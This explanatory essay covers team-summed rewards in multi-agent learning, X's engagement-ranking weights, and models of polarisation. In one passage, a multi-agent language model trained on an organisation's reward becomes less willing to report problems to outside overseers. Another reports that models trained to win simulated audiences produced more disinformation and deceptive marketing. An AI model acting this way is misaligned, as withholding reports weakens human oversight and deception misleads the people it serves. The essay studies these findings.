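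The summed-reward agents fell short on the quantity they were trained to maximise, so the fault must lie in their learning. Duque and colleagues suspect credit assignment, because noise in the training signal grows with the number of agents, but they did not test this separately. According to their analysis, agents improve faster early in training than their estimates of future reward do, so most advantages are positive and the extra term in Advantage Alignment works much like a summed reward. This effect fades once the estimates catch up. The method may therefore succeed partly because it gives agents something close to the summed reward at the start, when it can steer them away from selfish habits.

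### Help that nobody sees

The problem can be hard even without the noise of a large group. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, describes a small game with two agents. Each has a locked door and gets a reward of 0.5 for opening it. If both open their doors, each gets another 1. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must put it down for the other. It loses no reward by doing so. But an agent sees only the squares around it, and when it finds the key it can't tell whether its partner has already held it.

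The researchers tested nine algorithms, several of them designed for credit assignment. One of these, COMA, uses a counterfactual comparison much like the one in the difference reward. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some still opened their own doors, while others stopped dropping the key altogether and lost most of their individual rewards as well. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

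When the researchers gave each agent a record of its own last action, simple policy-gradient agents learned to leave the key for their partner, although some runs went much better than others. An agent that remembered dropping the key could connect that action with the later reward. The more specialised algorithms still failed, so methods built to assign credit don't always solve the problem. The rewards here combine an individual and a collective part, so this isn't a test of a pure sum.

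Training agents on the team's reward alone sometimes works. Zarov and colleagues cite experiments with the strategy game StarCraft in which agents trained this way, with a standard algorithm, performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment. They apply the same approach to language models in their own model, Avalon-M1-Mini.

### An organisation with one reward

Avalon-M1-Mini has 120 billion parameters and acts as both the CEO and the specialists described earlier. Zarov and colleagues trained it for 200 steps on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, scientific research and sports betting.

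The team's reward is the total of everything that any of its agents earned during the task, with no discount for later rewards:

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ,

where k runs over the agents and t over the tokens (the pieces of text) that each one wrote. For most tasks, 16 teams attempt the same problem, and the algorithm compares each team's R with the average. If a team did better than average, training makes every token that any of its agents wrote more likely. If it did worse, training makes them all less likely. A specialist who wasted three hours on a successful team gets the same encouragement as the colleague who solved the problem.

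Comparing teams on the same problem removes the noise from differences in problem difficulty, but it can't distinguish a good specialist from a bad one on the same team. Kimi K2.5's developers cited this ambiguity when they chose to train only the agent that assigns the work in Kimi K2.5, another multi-agent system.

Zarov and colleagues use a large number of attempts instead. Each training step used 200 groups of 16 attempts at first, and up to 900 groups later in training. Over that many attempts, useful actions appear in above-average teams more often than useless ones do. All the agents also share one set of weights, so what one learns is available to the rest. The researchers say the method needed these large batches and may not scale to teams of hundreds. That fits the simple model above, in which the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of teammates.

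Training also reduced a team's reward if it hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed or if an agent made errors in using its tools. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without a limit, a team that divided the work would earn no more than a single agent that took longer. For tasks such as growing a betting fund, the researchers replaced the ordinary comparison of rewards with one that makes the model more averse to losing everything.

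### What the scores show

Over the 200 steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks that the model had not trained on rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. This average includes the model working alone as well as teams with up to two, four and eight specialists, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with teamwork.

After training, teams with up to eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points over all 16. They did best on work that agents could divide or check for one another:

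| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 8 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| Hard software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5% | 23.5% |

Larger teams were not always better. A limit of four specialists gave 45.2 per cent on the proofs, and a limit of two gave 35.3 per cent on the software repairs.

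Teams also write far more text than a single agent, which explains much of their lead. When Zarov and colleagues made one agent keep working until it had written as much as the eight-specialist team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the benchmarks where the team had been ahead. Eight agents that worked separately, with a ninth copy of the model choosing the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team had a clearer advantage in speed. The researchers estimated that it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount.

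Avalon-M1-Mini did better as a team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which started from the same base model, did worse as a team on 12 of them than it did alone in the same software. This suggests that Avalon-M1-Mini learned to use the team during training, although the researchers note that Nemotron may have struggled because the software was unfamiliar.

The agents also changed how they worked together. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in 10 per cent of team attempts early in training and in almost 60 per cent near the end. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. In software projects, CEOs increasingly hired a lead engineer who built most of the program while others tested it. A team of nine can therefore learn useful ways of working without any estimate of what each agent contributed.

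The experiment can't show how much of this came from the summed reward. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks, with the same software and amount of computation. Such an agent might have improved just as much from practice alone. Comparing it with the team would show what team training adds, and comparing the team with one trained on difference rewards would show how much the lack of credit assignment reduces performance.

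### The trained model in social dilemmas

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on a collective reward would cooperate in situations it hadn't trained on. They ran the same games at ten points between steps 50 and 200.

The agents shared a fishery throughout without the stock collapsing, asking for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable catch. But the researchers told them what the sustainable catch was, which removed a calculation that many models had failed at in GovSim. The agents also already showed this restraint at step 50, so the later training can't have caused it.

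In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. At training step 50, agents contributed about half of their money. This rose to 81 per cent at step 100, fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and recovered to about half by the end of training. Agents began the game generously at every stage of training, but from step 150 onwards, in 71 per cent of runs, nobody contributed in the final round. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

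The stag hunt tests trust more than selflessness. Eight agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. The stag is worth more, but agents who choose it get nothing unless at least six do. A hare always gives four tokens. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training, and the group succeeded in about half as many rounds. The agents talked more about safety, but not more about their own interests, and after a failed hunt they doubted that enough others would join them. A group that wanted the highest total could still fail in this way, because choosing the stag raises the total only if enough others choose it too.

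The results of another game are harder to reconcile with a general concern for the total. Eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight. At training step 50, they spent 56 per cent of their tokens against the other team. This fell to about 2 per cent around step 150 and ended at 10 to 12 per cent. Instead, they mostly kept more tokens, up from 20 per cent to roughly half, and gave more to their own team. The shared pool never received more than 1 per cent of the tokens.

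Training had rewarded the model for its own organisation's success and had not included outside groups' rewards in the sum. A preference for its own team is consistent with that training. However, agents were already ignoring the common pool at step 50, and without a comparison model, the game can't show whether the summed reward encouraged this. It does show that training on one group's total reward did not produce concern for everyone affected.

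Zarov and colleagues found a similar limit in tests of human oversight. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became persistently less likely to report problems to people outside the organisation, possibly because training had never rewarded reporting.

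## Engagement as the quantity being added

Zarov and colleagues could reward their agents because each task came with some measure of success, but no such measure exists for how much a person benefits from reading a post. Platforms instead count actions such as likes and replies, so the total they maximise indicates benefit only as well as those actions do.

### How a post gets its score

A platform trains models on past behaviour to predict what each user will do with each post. It then gives post p a score for user u:

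S(u, p) = Σₖ wₖ × Pₖ(u, p).

Here k runs over the types of action, Pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and wₖ is a weight that the company sets. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of that user's feed. Each score sums over one user's possible actions, and adding the scores across users gives the platform's total.

In March 2023, Twitter, now called X, published the weights its algorithm gives to different types of engagement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done this before. Two readings of the file differ on how much a reply counts. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes. *How Twitter's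 Algorithm Really Works* gives 13.5 points for a reply and 0.5 for a like, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. The readings probably differ because the company changed the weights again soon after the release. It adjusts them often and keeps them separate from the code for that reason.

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friendly post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 2 per cent chance of liking a provocative post and a 0.8 per cent chance of replying to that. With weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the friendly post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.077. The provocative post scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.008 = 0.118, so it ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the friendly post.

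X published much more of its code in August 2026, including, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the parameters that weigh different signals. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release of the working weights to 13 August. The title means that copying a post's link is worth 40 likes. In that version a like still earned 0.5 points, but a reply earned only 5, or 20 if the two users followed each other. The two posts now come out in a different order depending on who wrote them:

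| Weights | Friendly post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, after the revision | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| August 2026, ordinary reply | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| August 2026, users follow each other | 0.090 | 0.170 |

The weights have since changed again. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by a user, Mick, from about the start of December 2026, puts a like at 0.708 points and a reply between mutual followers at 20. The weight for a predicted "not interested" is now −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. With these weights, the provocative post from a mutual follower scores 0.174 and the friendly one 0.111. But if the user also has a 0.2 per cent chance of marking the provocative post "not interested", its score falls to 0.063 and the friendly post ranks higher.

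Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, such posts get no points for predicted replies, but the public code doesn't include the final switch, so he could not confirm that the rule is in force. It is also unclear from the published weights how much viewing time matters. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced new models that predict how long people will look at a post and find posts that people read to the end. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, X has not disclosed how much influence these models have compared with the older signals.

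These scores determine the order of posts, but a post's reach isn't proportional to its score. Narayanan pointed out that doubling a post's score could more than double its reach or increase it by much less, because reach depends on how users respond and how the models then adapt.

### Impulses and considered preferences

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan questioned this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They imagined a platform that tries to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Its users make some choices on impulse and others after thought, and the two can conflict.

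In a simplified version of their model, a woman opens an app in which each post takes a minute that she could spend on something else worth 1 to her. At first the posts are worth 2 each, so she gains 1 from every post she reads. After each good post, the app has another with probability q. Once the good posts run out, the rest are worth nothing, and on reflection she would leave. But at that point, and again after each worthless post, she reads one more on impulse with probability p.

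On average she reads 1/(1 − q) good posts and p/(1 − p) worthless ones. Her net benefit from the session is therefore

1/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

Suppose the company starts with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 and tests two changes to the feed. One makes the feed harder to stop scrolling, and the other finds more good posts.

| Feed | Good posts | Worthless posts | Minutes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
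| Harder to put down (p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More good posts (q = 0.875) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the session by half. A company that measures minutes can't tell them apart, though one cuts the user's benefit by three quarters and the other nearly doubles it.

If the feed becomes still harder to put down, her sessions keep getting longer for a while. When p passes 5/6, she wastes more than five minutes per session on average, and the app is no longer worth opening. If she realises this, she deletes it, and engagement, which had been climbing towards ten minutes, drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derived both patterns in their fuller model: long sessions that bring little benefit, and users who suddenly quit after a series of changes that had each raised engagement.

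*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment comparing an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted with one that recommended what they ideally wanted. The results suggest that people are more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation and enjoy it more, but afterwards they feel that they spent their time less well and are less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

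Engagement can also reflect where a platform places an item. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early became more visible and gained further downloads. The same song could do well in one group and badly in another under identical conditions. The researchers measured song quality in a control group and found it a poor guide to popularity. A platform that trains on such data is therefore training partly on the effects of its own past rankings.

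### What Twitter's users said they wanted

If engagement measured what people want, an engagement-ranked feed should contain more of what they say they want than a chronological feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, the month before the company published its formula. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

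The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers normally vary).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
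| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. In politics, however, the algorithm's choices were angrier, and people wanted them less than the tweets they would have seen without it. Readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed, but also more happiness.

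This comparison of the feeds answers the common objection that some users see angry posts because they choose to follow angry accounts. The chronological feed contains those accounts too, so following them can't explain why the ranked feed showed more anger.

The effects are mostly modest and concern people's reactions to single tweets just after reading them. Later experiments address whether a feed changes political attitudes over weeks or months. Milli and colleagues recruited participants through an online crowd-working site, and these participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

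### Replies and values on X

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), examined why engagement might differ from what people care about. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the algorithm's "For You" feed. The researchers then used a language model they had trained on human judgements to estimate which values each post expressed.

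The researchers compared the order of each person's values with the order in which values appeared in posts. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse, and 0 no relation. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their priorities. For the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts, it was −0.15. Both correlations are fairly weak.

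The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study found a similar figure for Democrats (about −0.20) and a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The evidence that X's algorithm promoted values at odds with its users' own is therefore stronger for Democrats than for users as a whole.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggested that engagement may favour individualistic values, but the audit found a more mixed pattern. Although X promoted individualistic values slightly more than collective ones overall, the cluster it promoted most strongly contained collective values such as tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society. X demoted caring and concern for others, which are also collective values, along with the individualistic cluster that includes power and achievement.

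Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what participants did over the next 24 hours:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People reposted and liked posts that expressed their own values. Their replies hardly followed this pattern, as one would expect if some people reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the interactions, but the 2023 formula gave each one as much weight as 27 likes. If 100 interactions include 7 replies and 93 likes, the replies contribute 94.5 points and the likes 46.5. An algorithm with these weights could therefore learn mainly from the arguments people get into and show them more posts to argue with, which would draw more replies.

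The study doesn't show that this loop operates. Nobody assigned participants to different algorithms or weights, and Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The individual engagement figures come from 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of these were replies, the correlations in the last row are based on about 65 replies. The comparison also covers only posts from accounts that people follow, while the "For You" feed includes posts from strangers too. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein acknowledged that the gap between the parties might exist because X has more right-wing posts, or because Democrats are more likely to reply to posts they dislike.

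Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied publicly on 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared, that its account was no longer true. He wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger) in people's feeds, and that the company knew angry replies led to more of it. In July the company had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

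Bier's reply supports the researchers' explanation for the earlier period, since he describes the same loop from inside the company. His claim about the improvement is harder to assess because he gave no data, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says its writer's own feed suggested otherwise. The August code appears to contain the change, although there it adds 15 points to the ordinary 5, which makes a reply between mutual followers four times as valuable. This would help if people mostly quarrel with strangers, but it would also make a friend's provocative post rank higher, as the earlier example shows.

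If Bier is right, X largely removed a harm by changing one weight in a sum that it kept maximising, so the problem was the weight rather than the summing.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A user with perfect self-control might still use a platform that makes her worse off. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth studied this possibility in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to be honest because the researchers might act on their answers.

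Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students kept using the apps. Economists usually treat such amounts as a measure of how much the apps benefit their users. But when the researchers asked about everyone leaving, including the user, the average user was willing to pay $28 to have this happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

If the present situation, in which everyone uses TikTok, is set at zero, leaving alone puts the average user at −$59, and everyone leaving together puts her at +$28. Staying off TikTok while others use it therefore leaves her $87 worse off than if nobody used it. This loss is an externality that users impose on anyone who leaves, who may, for example, miss what her friends are talking about. A person who keeps using the app shows that she would rather be on it than left out, but she may still wish it didn't exist.

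This affects what a sum over users should contain. For 100 average users, adding up what each would need to be paid to quit while the others stayed gives a benefit of $5,900. Adding up what each would gain or lose if the app disappeared for everyone puts the benefit of its existence at −$2,800. The second total is also a sum of individual amounts, and a planner who maximised it would shut the app down. The first total is wrong because it values each person's use while taking everyone else's use as given.

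The experiment covers only four weeks and only students, who may fear missing out more than older users do. It also concerns whether the apps exist, not how they rank posts. A version of TikTok that never tried to maximise engagement could trap people in the same way if their friends were on it.

### What ranking teaches authors

So far we have treated the supply of posts as fixed, with the platform only choosing among them. But people who post can see which of their posts spread. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking works as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people learn from the results, and the material available to everyone gradually changes. He thinks this explains how experiments can find little short-term persuasion even if ranking does serious damage over time.

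An experiment could miss such a change, as a simple example shows. Suppose 10 per cent of posts are provocative, and ranking gives each of them 20 per cent more readers than an ordinary post. Suppose also that authors imitate what they see, so that the share of provocative posts written in each round equals their share of readers in the previous one. The ratio of provocative to ordinary posts then grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, rising from 1:9 to almost 1:1 after twelve rounds.

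| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 10.0% provocative | 11.8% |
| After twelve rounds | 49.8% provocative | 54.3% |

A researcher who compares the two feeds at the end finds a difference of 4.5 percentage points. But ranking has raised the provocative share of the chronological feed by about 40 points, and people who switched ranking off receive those posts too. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological feed in their own audit was not a neutral baseline if authors had already learned to write what the algorithm rewards. The calculation assumes that authors respond only to reach, but real authors also care about accuracy, reputation and their own opinions.

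In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested how strongly competition for an audience can change what an author writes. They trained small language models to win over readers simulated by another language model. In the social media version, the models wrote posts based on news articles and learned from the readers' preferences. Engagement with their posts rose by 7.5 per cent, while disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3 per cent. In similar contests with sales pitches and election messages, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. This happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stick to the truth.

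These are relative increases, so even the largest does not necessarily mean that most posts were false. Simulated readers may also be easier to fool than real ones, or differ from them in other ways, and the models were small even by 2025 standards. No platform ranked the posts, and the models became less truthful because they learned from what an audience preferred. This suggests that changing the ranking formula alone might not remove the pressure toward falsehood.

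In such a contest, each author maximises only its own audience, just as the orchard agents trained on their own rewards maximised only their own apples. When a reader has to pick one of two posts, one author's gain is the other's loss. If both learn to exaggerate, neither gains readers, and the readers get worse information. This can happen even if the platform is maximising a total, because the people and programs that supply its posts each maximise only their own share.

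### Why platforms count engagement anyway

Engagement has practical advantages that no replacement fully matches, and the first is quantity. Epstein and colleagues collected 31,536 views from 1,023 participants in the day after they installed the extension, with no effort from the participants. Milli and colleagues asked their participants about some twenty tweets each, and had to check that people were still paying attention by the end. Platforms do run surveys and offer buttons such as "Show less", but few people use them, so the answers are harder to predict for any given user and post.

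Stated preferences can also be unreliable, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear or describe habits they won't keep. An action at least shows what someone did when faced with a real choice. The evidence against replies and viewing time doesn't apply to every form of engagement, since some actions are close to considered judgements. Likes and reposts matched participants' values about as well as the accounts they chose to follow did, and a click on "not interested" records an explicit wish.

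Engagement is also somewhat related to whether people keep using a platform, which is what companies ultimately need. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But more time spent doesn't always lead to more return visits, as the example of the user who quits shows. They also cite a workshop in which 18 experts with experience of seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a commercial reason to look beyond engagement, though it could lose advertising revenue if the change reduces viewing time.

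Replacing engagement with people's stated wishes would correct only some of its faults. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how people felt about either side after reading. Twenty tweets is a small pool, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, and a platform with millions of posts might find civil opponents whom people would be glad to read. But a reader who enjoys attacks on the other party will still ask for them when surveyed, and that reader's score does not include the wishes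 of the people attacked.

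## How a sum over users can overlook polarisation

Even if a platform replaced engagement with a perfect record of what each user wants to see, the sum over users might still leave out polarisation. Polarisation depends on how users' opinions compare with one another, and no single user's record contains that comparison.

Opinion polarisation is the spread or clustering of opinions across a population. Let xᵢ be person i's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, and let x̄ be the average opinion of all n people. A common measure of polarisation is the variance:

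V = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²]/n.

A person's term in the variance can't be calculated from their opinion alone, because it also depends on the mean opinion x̄, which depends on everyone. Variance also equals half the average squared difference between the opinions of two randomly chosen people, so it describes pairs as much as individuals.

The total that recommender systems usually maximise contains no such comparisons. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe it as "linear and separable across users".

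### Four users and two feeds

Suppose four users hold opinions of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Each round, the platform shows every user either a neutral post, which gets 1.0 clicks on average, or a post slanted towards the side the user already favours, which gets 1.2. A neutral post leaves the user's opinion unchanged, while a slanted one pushes it 0.1 further from zero.

A platform that maximises clicks chooses the slanted post for everyone and gets 4.8 clicks a round instead of 4.0, a gain of 20 per cent. After five rounds, the opinions are −0.7, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Their variance has risen 17-fold, from 0.025 to 0.425.

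The platform would make the same choice for the fourth user whatever the other three believed, but the effect on polarisation would depend on their beliefs. If only the fourth user moved from 0.2 to 0.7, the variance would rise from 0.025 to 0.122. If the other three were already at 0.7, the same move would reduce it from 0.047 to zero. The fourth user's clicks are identical in both cases, so the platform can't use them to determine whether it is increasing or reducing polarisation.

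Polarisation also differs from extremity. If posts had pushed all four users 0.5 to the right, the users' opinions would be more extreme on average, but the variance of those opinions would still be 0.025.

### Putting the harm into the sum

Now suppose that people dislike living among neighbours whose opinions are far from their own, perhaps because those neighbours are hostile. Each round, every user loses the average squared distance between their opinion and the opinions of all four users, including their own. Added over the four users, this loss is eight times the variance of their opinions. If each click is worth 1 to the user, the totals are as follows.

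| Round | Variance with slanted feed | Total reward, slanted feed | Total reward, neutral feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 3.16 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 0.305 | 2.36 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 1.40 | 3.80 |
| All five | | 15.00 | 19.00 |

Over five rounds, the neutral feed now has the higher total. The platform still adds up individual rewards, so the earlier failure came from what each user's reward left out. The time horizon matters too, because a platform that looked only one round ahead would still choose the slanted feed.

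The new total is no longer separable. When one user moves away from the others, the distance grows for both people in each pair, so exactly half of the added penalty reduces the other users' rewards. A platform that maximised each user's reward separately would count only the half that reduces the moving user's own reward.

Including the harm in the sum doesn't guarantee that the platform will avoid it. If the users minded half as much, the two feeds would tie at 19.5, and if they minded less than that, the slanted feed would score higher. A designer who thinks polarisation is bad even when users don't mind it needs to add a separate term for polarisation.

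### Users who would rather mix

A model of how people choose platforms contains such a cost in its users' own rewards. Banisch, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *The social dilemma of online segregation*, simulated 500 users who choose among five platforms. Each user permanently holds one of two opinions, written as o = −1 or o = 1. If O is the average opinion on the chosen platform, the user's reward is

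r = (1 − μ) × o × O + μ × (1 − |O|).

The first part is approval from people who agree, and the second is the value of meeting a mixture of people. The number μ, between 0 and 1, is how much users care about the mixture. Each user gets 1 − μ on a platform where everyone agrees and μ on an evenly mixed one.

When μ is 0.7, each user earns 0.7 a round if the two sides mix and 0.3 if they separate, so the total for all 500 users is 350 instead of 150. But each user learns only from their own past rewards, and two runs with the same settings ended differently. In one, the two sides settled on separate platforms and users earned about 0.3 each. In the other, more than 80 per cent of users gathered on one mixed platform, where they earned close to 0.7 each.

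Once the sides have separated, no user can undo the damage alone. A user who moves to a platform full of opponents gets no approval, and the platform is still not really mixed, so their reward falls from 0.3 to about −0.3. They would gain only if many others moved too.

Banisch and colleagues worked out when mixing and separation are each stable in a simpler version with two platforms. Mixing gives a higher total when μ exceeds 0.5, but separation is the only stable outcome until μ reaches about 0.64. Between 0.64 and 0.79 either outcome can last, and above 0.79 the separate camps break up.

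As in the orchard, the loss arises because nothing in the system maximises the total reward. The researchers also tried opening a new platform and paying people a small bonus to use it. Paying only those in the minority on the new platform helped about four times as much as paying everyone who joined.

### Models of the feedback loop

In Banisch and colleagues' model, people's opinions never change and no algorithm chooses what they see. Other models add a recommender that learns from its users while influencing them.

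*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates users who play the prisoner's dilemma with their contacts and tend to copy those who do well. A user stuck with a defector can ask the recommender for a new contact. The paper measures engagement by these requests and social good by the final share of cooperators. Satisfied users make no requests, so a recommender can raise engagement by introducing people to defectors.

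Recommenders trained to maximise requests generally left few cooperators, although in networks of 30 users the best recommender left about half of the users cooperating. The model is about cooperation rather than opinions, but the fault is similar to the one in the four-user example. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. A sum of the users' own payoffs would therefore have favoured cooperation, whereas the sum of their requests rewarded the recommender when users were frustrated.

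De Pasquale and colleagues model opinions directly. Each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the platform shows a post with stance r. The opinion then moves part of the way towards the post:

new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the influence of a single post. The platform shows posts at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and posts at 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 will be at about 0.02 and 0.98 after thirty posts.

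The platform can weaken this loop by showing a random post with probability ε (the diversity parameter) instead of one that matches the user's side. Users above 0.5 then see posts with an average stance of 1 − ε/2. When ε is 0.2, their opinions stay near 0.9 and those of users on the other side stay near 0.1, unless a user crosses the midpoint. Random posts keep people away from the extremes, but the two groups remain far apart.

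De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users for 30 steps and repeated this 200 times for each value of ε. Showing users more random posts reduced polarisation but also reduced engagement. This trade-off is partly built into the model, which assumes that people engage more with posts they agree with. The researchers acknowledge that people also respond to posts that offend them.

Whether maximising engagement divides people also depends on the exact formula for engagement, that is, on what makes people engage. For simplicity, they suggest making engagement proportional to x × r. Taken literally, this formula gives the highest engagement when everybody sees posts at 1, including people who start near 0. A platform that maximised it would pull the whole population to one side, leaving almost no polarisation.

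Polarisation also depends on users' initial opinions. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users who can like, dislike or ignore a post and watch as much of it as they want. The recommender gives higher scores to posts that the user has liked and watched before and to posts that are popular with all users. Davidson and Ye varied how strictly it followed these scores instead of choosing at random.

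Engagement rose when the recommender followed the scores more strictly. In a population that started out mostly neutral, polarisation rose too, and at strict settings the average distance from the mean opinion grew by about 34 per cent. In some runs with this population, however, a single moderate post went viral and opinions gathered around it. A population that started in two camps became less polarised under the same recommender, so the critics' claim that raising engagement damages the shared good holds only for the population that started out mostly neutral.

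### A news ranking with human readers

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested part of the loop with people. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order. All ten covered the same event, and their sources ranged from the far left to the far right. Participants chose one article to read and then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

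People preferred articles from their own side, and they were about 9 per cent more likely to click on an article for each place higher it appeared in the list. About half of the readers with strong views would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists.

The researchers then recruited another 1,534 people and let each person's choices change the ranking for those who came later. One version had a single ranking for everyone and gave an article one point per click. The other had separate rankings for left, centre and right, and added 100 points whenever a reader would have liked or shared the article. The table shows where articles ended up on average, with 1 as the top position.

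| Ranking | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Separate, seen by left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Separate, seen by centre | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Separate, seen by right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the second version, readers on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and less often on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. The gap between the articles left and right readers clicked on grew for vaccination, immigration and climate change, but not for gender policies.

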